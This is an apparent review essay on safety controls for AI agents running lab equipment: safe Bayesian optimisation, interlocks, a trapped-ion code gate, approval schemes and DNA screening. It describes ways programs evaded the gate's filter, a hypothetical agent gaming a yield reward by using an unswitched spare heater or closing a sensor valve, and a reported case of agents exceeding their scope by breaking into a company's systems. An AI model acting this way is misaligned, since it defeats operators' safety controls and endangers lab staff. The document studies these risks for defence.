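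A stricter formulation applies the limit to every action, so safe runs can't make up for an unsafe one. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) requires g(xₜ) ≥ h in every round, where *g* measures how safe the chosen setting xₜ is and *h* is the threshold. Because the agent can only estimate *g* from noisy measurements, it can guarantee staying within the limit only with high probability.

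### Exploring outward from known safe settings

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often breaks safety limits in practice, as *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) points out. An algorithm called SafeOpt avoids this by giving the safety measurement a surrogate model of its own. It permits a setting only if a pessimistic estimate stays within the limit:

m(x) + βs(x) ≤ limit

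Here *m* is the predicted value, *s* is its uncertainty, and β sets how pessimistic the estimate is. If there are several limits, a setting has to satisfy all of them.

Suppose the pressure in the invented reactor is typically 6 bar, with a standard deviation of 2 bar and a length scale of 20 °C. The laboratory sets a limit of 7 bar, and β is 2. One run at 80 °C gave 4 bar. The formulas for a surrogate with a single result then give:

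| Temperature | Predicted pressure (bar) | Uncertainty (bar) | Pessimistic estimate (bar) | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 90 °C | 4.2 | 0.9 | 6.1 | Yes |
| 94 °C | 4.4 | 1.2 | 6.9 | Yes |
| 100 °C | 4.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 | No |
| 110 °C | 5.4 | 1.9 | 9.1 | No |

The predictions for 100 and 110 °C are below the limit, but they are too uncertain for the agent to treat those temperatures as safe. If the agent runs the reactor at 94 °C and measures 4.5 bar, the safe range grows to 106 °C. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) explains that SafeOpt divides its trials between settings that might give the best result and settings whose results could enlarge the safe range.

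The guarantee holds only under several assumptions:

- Someone knows at least one safe setting before the first run.
- The surrogate is right about how smoothly the pressure changes. If the true length scale is 10 °C instead of 20 °C, the first run justifies going only to 87 °C. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), SafeOpt also needs a setting for the steepest change possible.
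- The value of β is large enough for every estimate in the campaign to hold at once. With β at 2, a setting right at the limit still has about a 2% chance of exceeding it, and the agent tests such settings on purpose.
- The sensor measures the quantity that does the damage, and the noise estimate is correct.
- The same settings give the same pressure every time. *GoSafe* (2021) notes that existing uses of SafeOpt for robots considered the controller's settings but ignored the robot's state. A tube half full of tar would break this assumption.

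SafeOpt's smoothness assumption is its most worrying one in chemistry, because a runaway reaction is a sudden change and the model is most likely to be wrong where the danger is greatest. SafeOpt is better suited to tuning a motor or a laser whose behaviour changes gradually. It can also miss a better recipe on the far side of a dangerous region, because it only extends the range it started with.

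*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds a test for actions that lead from one state to another. Before its algorithm visits a state, it checks that there is a safe route back. This suits a vehicle that might get stuck in a ditch. Applied strictly, the test would rule out most chemistry, because mixing two liquids can't be undone. A laboratory therefore has to decide which samples it is willing to lose.

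### Safety gates and interlocks

SafeOpt relies on a model learned from data. Laboratories also need protections that stay the same whatever the agent has learned.

A safety gate is a fixed check on commands. In the reactor, the driver could refuse any request above 100 °C. An interlock acts on the equipment itself, as when a thermal switch cuts the heater's power at 120 °C. If the heater sticks on after a permitted request for 90 °C, the gate can't prevent overheating because it only checks commands, but the thermal switch will still cut the power.

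An instruction in a prompt cannot be relied on to block an unsafe action. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating the agent as a fallible operator, because the model may misread or misapply a written rule. AutoLabs's self-checks cannot be relied on for this either, because they consist of a language model rereading its own procedure.

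Where a safety check runs also matters. *EAA* (2026), a system for instruments that characterise materials, checks motor positions inside the tools that the agent calls. When a value is out of range, the tool returns an error and the agent can revise its request. But an agent that can also run general code might bypass the tool and connect to the motor directly. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents* therefore recommends enforcing limits in the device's firmware or in the control system that every program uses. *APEXA* (2026) does this for a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. Its control server runs five checks before any motor command, covering limit switches, position limits, unusually large moves, speed and how long a motor may run.

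*APEXA* reports a result of 0 in 200 for this gate across four language models, apparently meaning that no unsafe commands got through. The checks are ordinary code that always treats the same command the same way, so changing the model should make no difference. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how often the gate would fail on kinds of command that weren't tested.

A gate can also use a list of approved actions instead of a range. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent plans measurements on a chromatography instrument, which separates mixtures, but the laboratory's software runs only methods on an approved list. This is safer than a range because someone has considered each method as a whole, but the agent can't run a new method it invents.

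People still have to supply the right limits, because a standard driver can't be used to determine them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes this point about Anthropic's hardware standard. Someone also has to check whether each device's own firmware enforces a safety limit, since devices differ in this, according to *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026).

Several layers of protection are better than one, and the solar telescope described earlier has six. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* lists four: command validation, hardware interlocks, operator approval, and the facility's own rules. The paper implements only the validation, which passed all 120 of its fixed tests, but these were run with no microscope attached.

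The benefit of using several safety layers depends on the layers failing independently. If each of three layers misses one dangerous command in a hundred, and their failures are independent, only one dangerous command in a million gets past all three. But if someone enters a pressure limit of 100 bar instead of 10 in a settings file that all three layers read, all three will pass a command that bursts the tube.

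Some protections do not depend on software. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the force of its spring, even if every computer in the room is off. A laboratory can also use a heater too weak to reach a dangerous temperature, or run the reaction in one millilitre instead of one litre so that a failure releases less energy.

### The trapped-ion system

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thoroughly tested safety gate for code written by a language model. The gate is used at Duke University and the University of Maryland, in an experiment that holds charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields and controls them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes programs for ARTIQ, the software that times the equipment to the nanosecond.

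Writing a program doesn't give the agent permission to run it. Every call to the equipment needs a token tied to its exact contents, and the system checks a program in three steps before issuing one automatically:

1. A syntax check looks for forbidden instructions, such as those that start other programs on the computer.
2. A simulator on a separate machine runs the program and lists every operation that the hardware would carry out.
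3. The filter compares each operation with limits that the operator has set for that device, including frequencies, voltages and pulses.

No language model takes part in the decision. If the simulator is unavailable or can't reach a definite result, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person.

| Operation | What authorises it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary laser and voltage control within the limits | The automatic check |
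| Actions that could do irreversible harm, such as turning off the field that holds the ions | A person |
| Instruments outside the simulator, such as the generator that drives a magnetic coil | A person |
| The valve and high-voltage line that let oxygen into the chamber | Nothing, because the filter rejects any program that uses them |
| The oven that supplies atoms to the trap | Nothing, because the agent has no connection to it |

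Turning off the trap's field loses all the ions, and someone has to reload the trap. Reloading takes time, but the apparatus isn't broken, so the team's idea of an irreversible action includes losing a sample.

The automatic check can miss some of a program's commands because the simulated detector always reports zero light. For example, if a program applies 1 volt when the ion is dark and 50 volts when it is bright, the simulator follows only the dark branch, and the filter never checks the 50 volts. The syntax check rejects programs with obvious branches of this kind, so the agent mostly can't write code that reacts to a measurement partway through a run.

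#### What the agent did with the equipment

At Duke, the agent worked with a calcium ion and a molecular ion in the same trap. It wrote a series of five calibration stages, from cooling the ions to measuring how long a quantum state lasts. Apart from the starting prompt and facts about the equipment, it needed advice in only one stage.

The agent also drove a magnetic coil to cancel power-line interference, which had made the signal collapse after about 180 microseconds. With the correction, the quantum state lasted about 1,480 microseconds. The operators had to advise the agent repeatedly on this task because it kept refining methods that had stopped helping. This was not a safety failure, but the gate would not have caught it if it had been, and a program that stays within every limit can still run a meaningless experiment.

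#### The attack on the filter

In Maryland, the team ran the same software on a second ion-trap system without using any signal from trapped ions. They tested the filter there with 1,932 programs and ran about 250 further tests of its internal connections. The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts among the programs. It rejected every program that openly exceeded a limit, including some that built up a forbidden value over many small steps. Attempts to reuse a spent token or forge the log also failed.

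Some of the other programs did get through, and Wang and colleagues describe three open gaps:

- A program can disguise a forbidden instruction so that the syntax check doesn't recognise it.
- The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, so the real equipment may behave differently from the list of operations that the filter checked.
- A scan of the program folder can run a file that the agent has written before the filter has reviewed it. The team left this path open for the time being to keep the agent efficient.

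The last gap is the most serious. The paper states elsewhere that the agent cannot act on the apparatus without passing the gate, but the scan lets it do so. The paper is also inconsistent about devices that the operator forgot to list. In the description of the design, they go to a person for review, but in the table of test results, they pass unchecked. A laboratory that adopts the software should test this before connecting anything dangerous.

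QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* reports that the filter blocked every unsafe or disallowed request, but also that it approved some requests through gaps that remain open. Both statements can be true only if "unsafe" excludes programs that hid what they were doing. The team designed the filter for an agent that makes honest mistakes, and the results are strong for that purpose. Every successful evasion called a device indirectly, and none of the calibration scripts did, so the team plans to permit only the forms found in ordinary calibration code.

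### Designs with less testing on hardware

*Safe-SDL* covers more kinds of hazard than the trapped-ion gate, but it offers much less evidence. One of its tools is a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive while the equipment is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κh

so the equipment may approach the edge only more and more slowly. For a reactor that must stay below 100 °C, *h* can be 100 − T, and the condition becomes

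dT/dt ≤ κ(100 − T)

With κ at 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by up to 4 °C a minute at 60 °C but by only 1 °C a minute at 90 °C. If the agent requests 3 °C a minute, the controller allows it at 60 °C but reduces it to 1 °C a minute at 90 °C. The controller always makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. The guarantee requires an accurate model of the reactor and a cooler strong enough to make the correction, so it fails if the reaction produces heat faster than the cooler can remove it.

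*Safe-SDL* also borrows from databases, where a transaction either finishes completely or has no effect. The system records a request, reserves the equipment, simulates the action, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries out the action and confirms the outcome. If a step fails, the system stops and rolls back. But rolling back can't remove a catalyst already added to a flask, so nearly all the protection comes from the simulation and the check before the action.

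The best example of the framework in *Safe-SDL* is an agent that tries to add all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts that the temperature would jump to 300 °C, so the system blocks the command, and the agent adds the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes instead. The paper calls this a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or give measured temperatures. It supports the framework with theory and with systems that other groups built, and reports no controlled test of whether the whole framework prevents accidents.

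By contrast, Diao, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Laboratory Agent via Customized Domain-Specific Language Model and Modular AI Interface*, tested their design on a real scanning probe microscope, which moves a fine tip over a surface to image single atoms. Small language models interpret a request and plan the work, and separate fixed software verifies the commands and carries them out. The system kept the microscope stable at room temperature, which is difficult. This is good evidence that separating planning from execution doesn't interfere with delicate work, but weaker evidence that the fixed software stops dangerous commands. Showing that would require a test like the one in Maryland.

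*LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks that run while a robot moves. It tested them only in a virtual laboratory.

| Design | Tested on real equipment | Tested or argued in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped-ion gate | Calibration at Duke, and the attack on the filter with control hardware in Maryland | Simulation of each program before it runs |
| Diao and colleagues | Stable operation of a microscope | – |
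| *Safe-SDL* | No experiment of its own | Theory and analysis of other systems |
| *LabGuard* | None | Robots in a virtual laboratory |

### What models know about laboratory hazards

Gates matter partly because models do not reliably recognise danger themselves. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. GPT-4o answered 86.55% of the text-only questions correctly. No model scored above 70% on the scenarios, which were harder because the models had to list the hazards without options to choose from.

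GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o, scored highest at listing hazards, with 67.85%. It wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the expected answers. When every model had to list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o did better. The models averaged 70% at naming the most common hazards but only 53% at spotting improper operation, which is more relevant to an agent that operates equipment. Letting models look up reference material often made the results worse.

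*LabOPBench* (2026) tested newer models on a wider set of laboratory decisions, including 21 questions about experimental safety. Of the two safety scores it gives each model, GPT-5.5 had the highest pair, 42.9% and 50.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 33.3% and 40.5%. With 21 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 11 percentage points, so the ranking means little. The questions also differ from those the older models answered, so the lower scores don't show that models have got worse. Both models already have successors, but these results give no reason to drop the gates.

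Written questions also don't test whether an agent can notice a hazard in a room. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark that uses images as well as text, notes that some hazards, such as transparent glassware, are easy to miss.

An agent's knowledge of hazards is most useful where no gate applies. In one *LabSafety Bench* scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. A temperature limit would allow this, but the vapour can catch fire. An agent that recognised the danger could ask for a closed vessel or tell staff that they need a vapour sensor. Labs can reasonably use a model to look for missing limits, as long as it can't remove existing ones.

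### When an interlock looks like a fault

Silver and Sutton claim that learning from experience can make agents safer. When a part breaks, such an agent could "observe and learn to circumvent malfunctioning hardware", whereas a fixed program may carry on as before.

Claude's success with QuEra's laser supports them, although failed attempts there wasted only seconds. But an agent that misdiagnoses a fault can make it worse, as Claude did with the bubbles in Genentech's trial.

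An agent may mistake a safety shutdown for an equipment fault. Suppose a reactor has a switch that cuts power to the heater when the pressure gets too high. The agent requests 95 °C, but the temperature falls and no product appears. These readings could mean that the heater is broken or that the switch has cut its power. Switching to a spare heater is a good idea if the first one is broken, but it could burst the tube if the pressure is too high.

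A reward based on yield makes this worse. Suppose a hot recipe yields 70% but trips the switch in one run out of five, and those runs yield nothing, so it averages 56%. A cooler recipe that never trips the switch yields 60%, so the agent learns to prefer it, as the engineers intended. But if the agent finds a spare heater that isn't wired through the switch, the hot recipe averages 70% there for as long as the tube survives. Subtracting 100 points for every trip doesn't help. It cuts the hot recipe's score on the main heater from 56 to 36, but the score on the spare heater stays at 70 because runs there can't trip the switch.

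An error code such as "pressure interlock open" would help an agent that is trying to follow the laboratory's rules, but it doesn't change which action earns the most reward. The agent therefore must not be able to control the interlock. It may read the interlock's state, but it should have no command that resets the switch or changes its threshold. The switch should cut power to every heater, including the spare, and a person should reset it at the machine after finding out why it opened.

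The agent can also affect what the interlock measures. If it controls a valve between the tube and the pressure sensor, it can close the valve, and the sensor will keep showing a safe pressure while the tube fills.

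## Approving, supervising and stopping experiments

A person watching the reactor might notice the closed valve and switch off the pump. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting over long periods will give people fewer chances to intervene, which they say "requires a high bar of trust and responsibility". They don't explain how a laboratory would meet that bar.

### Levels of autonomy

The supervision an agent needs depends partly on which decisions people let it make. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes a scale of autonomy for shared facilities such as synchrotrons, where visiting scientists typically have an instrument for two to four days.

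| Level | What the system does | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing by itself, because a person runs the experiment | |
| 1 | Follows a fixed script, even if the sample degrades | |
| 2 | Adjusts the measurement using simple readings | QuEra's laser script |
| 3 | Finds and measures features that people have specified, within set limits | |
| 4 | Plans a campaign across many samples, while a person can veto its plans | The Toronto agent described below |
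| 5 | Forms hypotheses and tests them without people | The A-Lab |

Le Houx puts the A-Lab at level 5, and the definitions suggest the other two placements. But *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) puts the A-Lab one step below the top of a similar scale, with Adam. The highest level of another scale, described by the chemical-industry society SCI, requires machines to maintain themselves. Level 5 seems generous for the A-Lab, which worked through a list of target compounds instead of choosing its own questions.

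Le Houx considers level 5 an unacceptable risk for shared national facilities, because failures are costly and every visitor brings a different experiment. But a scripted machine that handles a toxic gas can be more dangerous than an autonomous one that mixes food colouring. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore recommends reporting autonomy separately from reliability and risk. Scientists don't always want more autonomy. In a survey by Hung, Yager and colleagues that received 102 responses, some materials researchers preferred partial automation for their work.

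### What a person approves

A person can approve each command, each protocol (a complete written procedure), or a whole campaign with fixed limits. Suppose a campaign has 10,000 operations and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one:

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours

Reviewing AutoDNA's 11,382 operations would take about 95 hours, or more than two working weeks, and the machine would have to wait for each decision.

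Suppose the same 10,000 operations come from 50 protocols, and 100 of the operations produce an unexpected result that a person has to look at. The other review times in the table are also invented.

| What the person approves | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | 10,000 × 30 seconds | 83 hours |
| Each protocol, plus exceptions | 50 × 20 minutes + 100 × 5 minutes | 25 hours |
| The campaign's limits, plus exceptions | 2 hours + 100 × 5 minutes | 10 hours |

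Laboratories can also set different approval rules for different types of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for agents that run scientific computing jobs, lets an agent read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. The agent needs permission to submit a job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where it might change its own permission settings. The developers have not yet allowed any type of action to run without approval rules.

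A laboratory could let its agent read a thermometer freely but require approval before it opens a new bottle. The agent should ask before some actions even when the task clearly requires them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes between what a task authorises and what a person would prefer to be asked about. For example, a chemist who has approved a measurement may still want to be asked before the agent uses up the last of a rare sample.

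### A campaign with one approval

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* reports a trial of campaign approval on a real instrument at the University of Toronto. People prepared a plate with 28 wells, most of which tested ways of making a dye. An agent then chose the order in which to measure the wells on a chromatography instrument, interpreted the results and decided which measurements to repeat.

Before a campaign, the agent drafts limits from the expert's requirements. The limits cover the goal, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections (one injection is one measurement), and the wells the agent may use. The expert approves the limits once and separately switches on the agent's access to the instrument.

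The agent made 465 tool calls, many of them to read or analyse data, and submitted 31 injections. Approving each injection at 30 seconds apiece would have taken about 15 minutes, but someone would have had to be available throughout. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

The software refused or deferred 12 requests. Most would have caused waste or conflicts, such as measuring a well twice or using the instrument during someone else's session. Once, the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had switched on its access. When the software refused, the agent posted the request for the researcher to see.

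About 20 minutes after approving the campaign with a limit of 20 injections, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record without a new approval. The change was harmless here, but a limit isn't reliable if people can change it without approval.

The number of injections a person approves can also affect how the agent searches. The Toronto team replayed the recorded data with different injection limits. The agent usually found the best well at about its seventh injection. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it tested them in order and reached the best one at the 21st, though the team ran only one replay with that limit.

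OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents exceeded their authorised scope during a cybersecurity evaluation by breaking into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a comparable laboratory incident, an agent would get around a limit on real equipment and do something nobody had authorised. Two trials came close, but neither qualifies. In Maryland, programs got past the trapped-ion filter, but researchers had written them to test it. In Toronto, the software blocked the early injection, and the agent never exceeded its budget or used an unapproved method. One campaign is little evidence of how often such incidents happen elsewhere.

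### What reviewers miss

A person who approves commands one at a time sees every command but is likely to stop reading carefully after a few hundred harmless requests. Reviewing whole protocols makes it easier to notice steps in a dangerous order. But the reviewer can't see the bench, so "Add 50 microlitres from bottle 3" looks correct even if someone has put the wrong liquid in bottle 3.

In campaign approval, the reviewer judges a range of experiments that nobody has listed individually. If the agent can set five ingredients to ten levels each, the limits allow 100,000 recipes. Each ingredient may be safe on its own at every level, but one combination may give off a toxic gas. The Toronto checks would not catch this, because they control access to the instrument and don't assess chemical hazards.

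Reviewing exceptions works only if the system recognises them. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 operations go wrong. The software flags 100 operations, including 45 of the 50 faults. The reviewer sees those 45 and 55 false alarms, while the other five faults go unnoticed among 9,900 operations that look normal. If the reviewer also checks 200 of these at random, the chance of finding even one of the five is about

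1 − (1 − 200/9,900)⁵ ≈ 10%

Random checks are therefore a poor way to find rare faults. The standards and empty wells described earlier work better because they can reveal a fault that affects many samples at once.

### Why stopping is an action

Stopping everything when something goes wrong can make matters worse. Suppose the earlier reaction, which would warm its mixture by 120 °C if no heat escaped, is three-quarters complete and the mixture is at 80 °C. If the emergency stop cuts power to the whole reactor, the cooler stops too, and the rest of the reaction can warm the mixture by another 30 °C, to 110 °C.

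The reactor needs a defined safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that laboratories identify hazardous states in advance and decide how the equipment will stop safely and who may restart it. Some examples:

| Equipment | What can happen if it simply stops | Safe state | How to reach it without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
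| Reactor | Heat builds up | Feed closed, with the cooler and stirrer running | A valve that springs shut, and a cooler with backup power |
| Telescope | Rain falls on the mirror | Dome closed | A rain sensor wired to the dome motor, with a battery |
| Robotic arm | The arm drops an open tube | Arm still, with the gripper closed | Brakes and a gripper that hold when the power fails |
| Underwater vehicle | It sinks or drifts away | Floating at the surface | A weight that drops off when the power fails |

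The equipment must be able to reach the safe state without the model, because the model may have failed or may be causing the problem. A person's stop button should connect directly to the equipment's controller, since a message in a chat window works only if the model reads it and acts on it.

A watchdog timer can deal with a crash of the agent program. For example, the program might send the reactor's controller a signal every ten seconds, and the controller would move the reactor to the safe state if three signals in a row were missing. The timer can't detect bad decisions by an agent that is still running, so the controller also needs its own temperature and pressure sensors.

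Handing control to a person does not by itself put the equipment in a safe state. At Le Houx's level 3, the system returns control to people immediately when the data fall outside the range in which its model is reliable. If a reactor is warming by 4 °C a minute and becomes dangerous after another 20 °C, someone has to act within five minutes. If the person on call lives 20 minutes away, automatic controls must make the reactor safe first and then alert that person.

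In Toronto, the emergency stop blocks new submissions and keeps the agent from continuing until a person releases the stop. This suits chromatography, where a run already under way normally finishes by itself, but it wouldn't be enough for a reactor that needs cooling. The team never used the stop during the campaign. A laboratory could test its own stop by filling the equipment with water and pressing the button at different points in a procedure.

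After a stop, a flask may contain half of an ingredient when the agent's plan allows only for all or none. Someone should check the samples before the agent continues, because repeating the last command could add too much.

### Misuse of remote and automated laboratories

All these measures rely on the good intentions of the person giving instructions. Dangerous biological or chemical work has traditionally required tacit, hands-on skill, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes as one of the main historical safeguards against misuse. A robotic laboratory could weaken this safeguard by doing the skilled work for anyone who can send a request.

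Remote access adds another difficulty, because the customer and the robots may be in different countries. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, says that current biosecurity policy doesn't address the combination of capable models and remote laboratories. It describes proposals for these laboratories to verify their customers and share security standards, as many DNA suppliers already do.

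Safety controls on the equipment can't replace such checks. An interlock keeps a tube from bursting regardless of the experiment's purpose, but a dangerous experiment can stay within every temperature and pressure limit. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* also points out that no physical interlock can prevent the release of harmful information.

There is still limited evidence on uplift, meaning how much AI increases what a person can do. In 2025, the organisation Active Site tested whether language models helped novices with laboratory work. *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, a later study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the study found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the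 only obstacle.

This result is only partly reassuring. Newer models may give better advice, and because the participants had to do the work themselves, the trial doesn't show what a novice could do with a robotic laboratory. Testing that safely would require harmless tasks of similar difficulty, with some novices using the robots and others working by hand.

### Screening and biosafety review

Many biological experiments need synthetic DNA, so suppliers are well placed to screen orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says his company and others compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of an order matches, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system", because a supplier that skips the checks may win the sale.

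Screening also works less well when a sequence doesn't resemble a known threat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that existing screening did not reliably detect some AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. The researchers disclosed the weakness responsibly, and improved software detected many more of these variants. The paper recommends combining sequence checks with customer verification and considering related orders together.

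In the United States, a policy known as NSTM-6 replaced the 2024 screening framework on 5 November 2026. It follows a 2025 executive order and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
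- The suppliers must verify customers, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violations can end a recipient's funding and exclude it from federal funding for up to five years.

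The rule on benchtop machines is the most relevant to automated laboratories, because an agent with its own synthesiser doesn't need to place an order. Earlier US guidance, which ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarises, only recommended such checks.

Experts quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, welcomed the new US policy's move from voluntary to verified screening of synthetic DNA but pointed out several gaps. The policy doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own, privately funded buyers, or laboratories abroad that receive no US funding. The agency that has to enforce the standards may also not get enough money.

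A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the bill with a similar House bill and pass the result. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are also working on screening. Hopkins argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that US requirements could spread because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

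Unlike DNA screening, which checks a material, biosafety review considers the whole experiment. A US policy dated 20 July 2026 requires institutions with federal life-sciences funding to assess all their proposed and ongoing life-sciences research for specified risks (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*). The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which includes work that could make a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread. It also calls for further legislation to cover all US organisations (Jones Day, 2026).

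The July policy covers research with a substantial risk of a prohibited outcome, even if nobody is seeking that outcome. An institution that uses an agent therefore has to consider every experiment the agent could choose within its limits, not just the first, and review the project again if someone widens those limits. Otherwise, the agent could move from an approved experiment to one that the reviewers never considered.

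### Whether logs make supervision easier

Automated laboratories have a clear advantage over ordinary ones because they can record nearly everything they do. A technician may pick up the wrong bottle without noticing and list the intended one in the notebook, whereas a robot that scans each bottle records which one it used.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a record that matches each line of code with video of the robot and a history of every well. If well 40 gives a strange result, a scientist could watch the video of the robot filling it. Automated laboratories can also check every command before it runs, which nobody can do with a technician's hand movements.

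Good records didn't prevent the mistake at the A-Lab, but they let both outside critics and the laboratory's own team re-examine the original X-ray patterns in the dispute that followed.

A log may record that the robot dispensed 50 microlitres when the tip was blocked and nothing came out. A camera can help catch such problems, but the laboratory has to measure how often the camera system misses them before relying on it. Software that the agent can't alter should write the log, or a faulty agent could corrupt the evidence of its own mistakes. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* argues that instruments should supply evidence that software can check, while people interpret the results and keep control of decisions with serious consequences.

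Good records make an automated laboratory easier to audit, but they don't help stop an accident in progress unless someone reads them in time. A technician who smells a solvent leak can act at once.

### Who is responsible for harm

Suppose the reactor's tube bursts and injures someone. Several parties could be at fault:

- The operator may have approved a pressure limit of 100 bar instead of 10.
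- The laboratory may have failed to maintain the relief valve or train the operator.
- The model's developer may have sold it for laboratory control while knowing that it often ignored error messages.
- The equipment maker may have supplied a driver that confused millilitres with microlitres.

In many countries, liability depends on whether each party took reasonable care and whether a product was defective, so more than one party may have to pay damages. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* warns that responsibility becomes harder to assign when an agent works across institutions. A university might approve the goal while a company runs the model and a remote laboratory carries out the experiment.

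The US research policies are clearer about who must comply. They place duties on researchers, institutions and suppliers, and NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. If an agent used federal money to order DNA from an uncertified supplier, the institution would probably be held responsible.

The most difficult case is one in which an agent causes damage by choosing a permitted setting that nobody foresaw would be dangerous. Le Houx draws a liability threshold between levels 3 and 4, where safety starts to depend on the agent's judgement instead of a person's. Le Houx argues that if a level 4 agent damages equipment, responsibility extends beyond the operator to the process that certified the agent. Le Houx therefore wants each such system to have a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough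 for a stated use. A safety case may not hold after the developer replaces the agent's model, so the laboratory would need to control when the model changes.

It makes sense to hold the laboratory responsible first, because it sets the limits, installs the interlocks and decides whether to use an agent at all. But it can't inspect the model's weights or every line of a manufacturer's driver, so developers and manufacturers should remain responsible for faults that only they could have found.

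Assigning responsibility also requires a record of who approved what. The Toronto system links each action to the project owner's account. The researcher had formally approved only 20 campaign injections, and the agent stopped at 20. If it had made a 21st and damaged the instrument, however, the campaign record would have allowed that injection.

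## Whether slow experiments limit the pace of AI

Approvals, safety checks and careful restarts add time to experiments that are already slow. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time it takes to act in the world and observe the results may be a "natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement", which they count as a safety benefit. Their example is a new drug, which still needs trials on people however quickly an AI designs it.

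The example doesn't quite fit the claim. A slow trial delays the drug, but it delays better AI only if the AI has to learn something from the trial in order to improve. For the brake to hold back AI itself, three premises have to be true:

1. AI can't keep improving without physical experience.
2. That experience takes time that nobody can compress.
3. Neither parallel trials nor simulation can replace it.

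Silver and Sutton apply the brake only to advances that rely on physical experience, and they don't estimate how much of AI's improvement does.

### Whether AI needs physical experience to improve

Much AI research is done entirely on computers, by changing a program, running it and measuring the result. Mathematics, which also needs no laboratory, gives some idea of how fast such work can go. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes the problem of finding the largest network in which each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are within a given number of steps of each other. A public table gives the records for 126 versions of the problem, and its log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 versions. The log is incomplete for earlier years, and it can't be used to work out how much of the increase is due to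 AI.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make the most detailed case that AI research could escape the brake. A better AI system can go back to work on AI research almost immediately, whereas better chips have to wait for factories. Their model is

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up whenever λ is larger than β. Estimates from past data are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

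The estimate is fragile because it leaves out limits on computing power and data, and because the uncertainty ranges for two of the three research fields behind the averages include values at which progress would slow down instead. The feedback also doesn't seem strong enough yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that a one-point rise on a common index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% and rising.

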